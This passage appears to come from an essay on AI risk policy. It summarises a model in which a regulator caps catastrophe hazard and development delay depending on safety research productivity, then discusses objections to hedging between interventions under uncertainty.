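Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can meet two goals at every level of safety research productivity it can't rule out. The regulator wants to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and how far development falls behind schedule, because a foreign rival might overtake if development is too slow.

In the model, a developer divides its growing computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Some danger comes from operating the current model and some from advancing to a stronger one. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

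monthly hazard = (danger of operating + danger of advancing) × e^(−S)

The numbers follow a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The regulator allows up to 12 months of delay and caps the hazard at about 0.049 a month. Without safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times that cap, so S must be at least the natural logarithm of 57, or about 4.05.

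Gan measures productivity relative to a value fitted to the group's judgement that capping each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. At that value, a developer that used all its computing power for safety could add 0.236 to S each month. It has at most 30 months, so the lowest productivity at which both promises are possible is

4.05 / (0.236 × 30) = 0.57

Below 0.57 of the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises. At 0.57, the developer would have no computing power left for development, so the real requirement is higher. Gan shows that 0.69 is enough if the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the developer can repeat the path with an eighth of its resources instead of half and spend the rest on safety.

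At a productivity of 0.69, this policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two and a half years. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, another version of the policy reduces the loss to 4.1 percent and also leaves a risk of 8 percent. For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, the paper doesn't establish whether both promises are possible.

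The regulator therefore needs a defensible minimum for the productivity of safety research, much as the break-even analyst needs one for net efficacy. If the research might achieve almost nothing, the regulator has to choose between risking more danger and risking a longer delay. A ceiling on hazard limits the danger, but the delay grows to 25 months if productivity is half the fitted value. Fixing the shares of computing power instead holds the delay at 12 months and lets the danger vary.

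Reserving fixed shares of computing power can backfire. One proposal sets aside 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. If safety research has no effect, Gan's version, which leaves 7.7 percent for advancing AI, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because the developer spends longer operating each dangerous model. Making developers use older models for their research raises that chance by 16.8 points.

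By contrast, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later moves through the most dangerous stages faster. That result assumes that faster progress doesn't make each step more dangerous, an assumption many advocates of a slower pace would dispute.

These figures follow from one group's judgements and are not estimates. The model also assumes that the developer obeys and that early safety knowledge still works on later models. If half of that knowledge became useless as AI advanced, the policy would need a productivity above the fitted value. A regulator who wanted both promises would have to find out how quickly researchers produce safety methods and how well those methods work on stronger models.

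### Objections to hedging

A robustly positive option isn't necessarily better than one that isn't robustly positive. DiGiovanni makes this point about maximality, the rule that one option is better than another only if it does better under every admissible distribution. The 40/60 split of A and B beats doing nothing in both scenarios, so doing nothing is a mistake. But in the first scenario A removes 4 percent of the risk and the split removes only 1 percent, so the split isn't better than A, and maximality permits both.

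A funder would prefer the split only if they cared specifically about doing better than inaction. St Jules has that preference but calls it personal, and concedes that it seems to give inaction a special status that people who care only about consequences would usually reject. Aversion to making things worse has the same weakness. A regulator may still have a good reason to prefer the split, because people who disagree about the scenarios can all accept it.

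A donor who hedges also has to decide whether to balance their own spending or the whole field's. If other funders already spend nine units on A and one on B, the field's combined spending does harm in the second scenario. A new donor who divides a unit between A and B has a balanced portfolio but barely changes the field's total. To make the field's spending helpful in both scenarios, donors would have to add more than five units to B and none to A.

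Other people's reactions can undo a hedge. DiGiovanni considers a measure that stops someone else's project of uncertain sign. Suppose the 40/60 split attracts staff from a project that would have removed 3 percent of the risk in the first scenario and added 3 percent in the second. Losing that project changes the split's effect from +1 percent in both scenarios to −2 percent in the first and +4 percent in the second. The split is no longer robust, because it now adds risk in the first scenario, even though the project it displaced wasn't robust either.

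Hedges can also have unknown side effects, and a third measure that covers a gap between the first two may create another. St Jules notes that funders can leave some side effects to be offset later, but this helps only if the harm is visible and reversible. Before relying on a hedge, an analyst can at least calculate how much overlooked harm it could withstand. If B had a side effect that raised the risk in both scenarios, the even split would stop helping in the second scenario once that side effect reached 1 percent of the existing risk. The 40/60 split could withstand about 1.7 percent.
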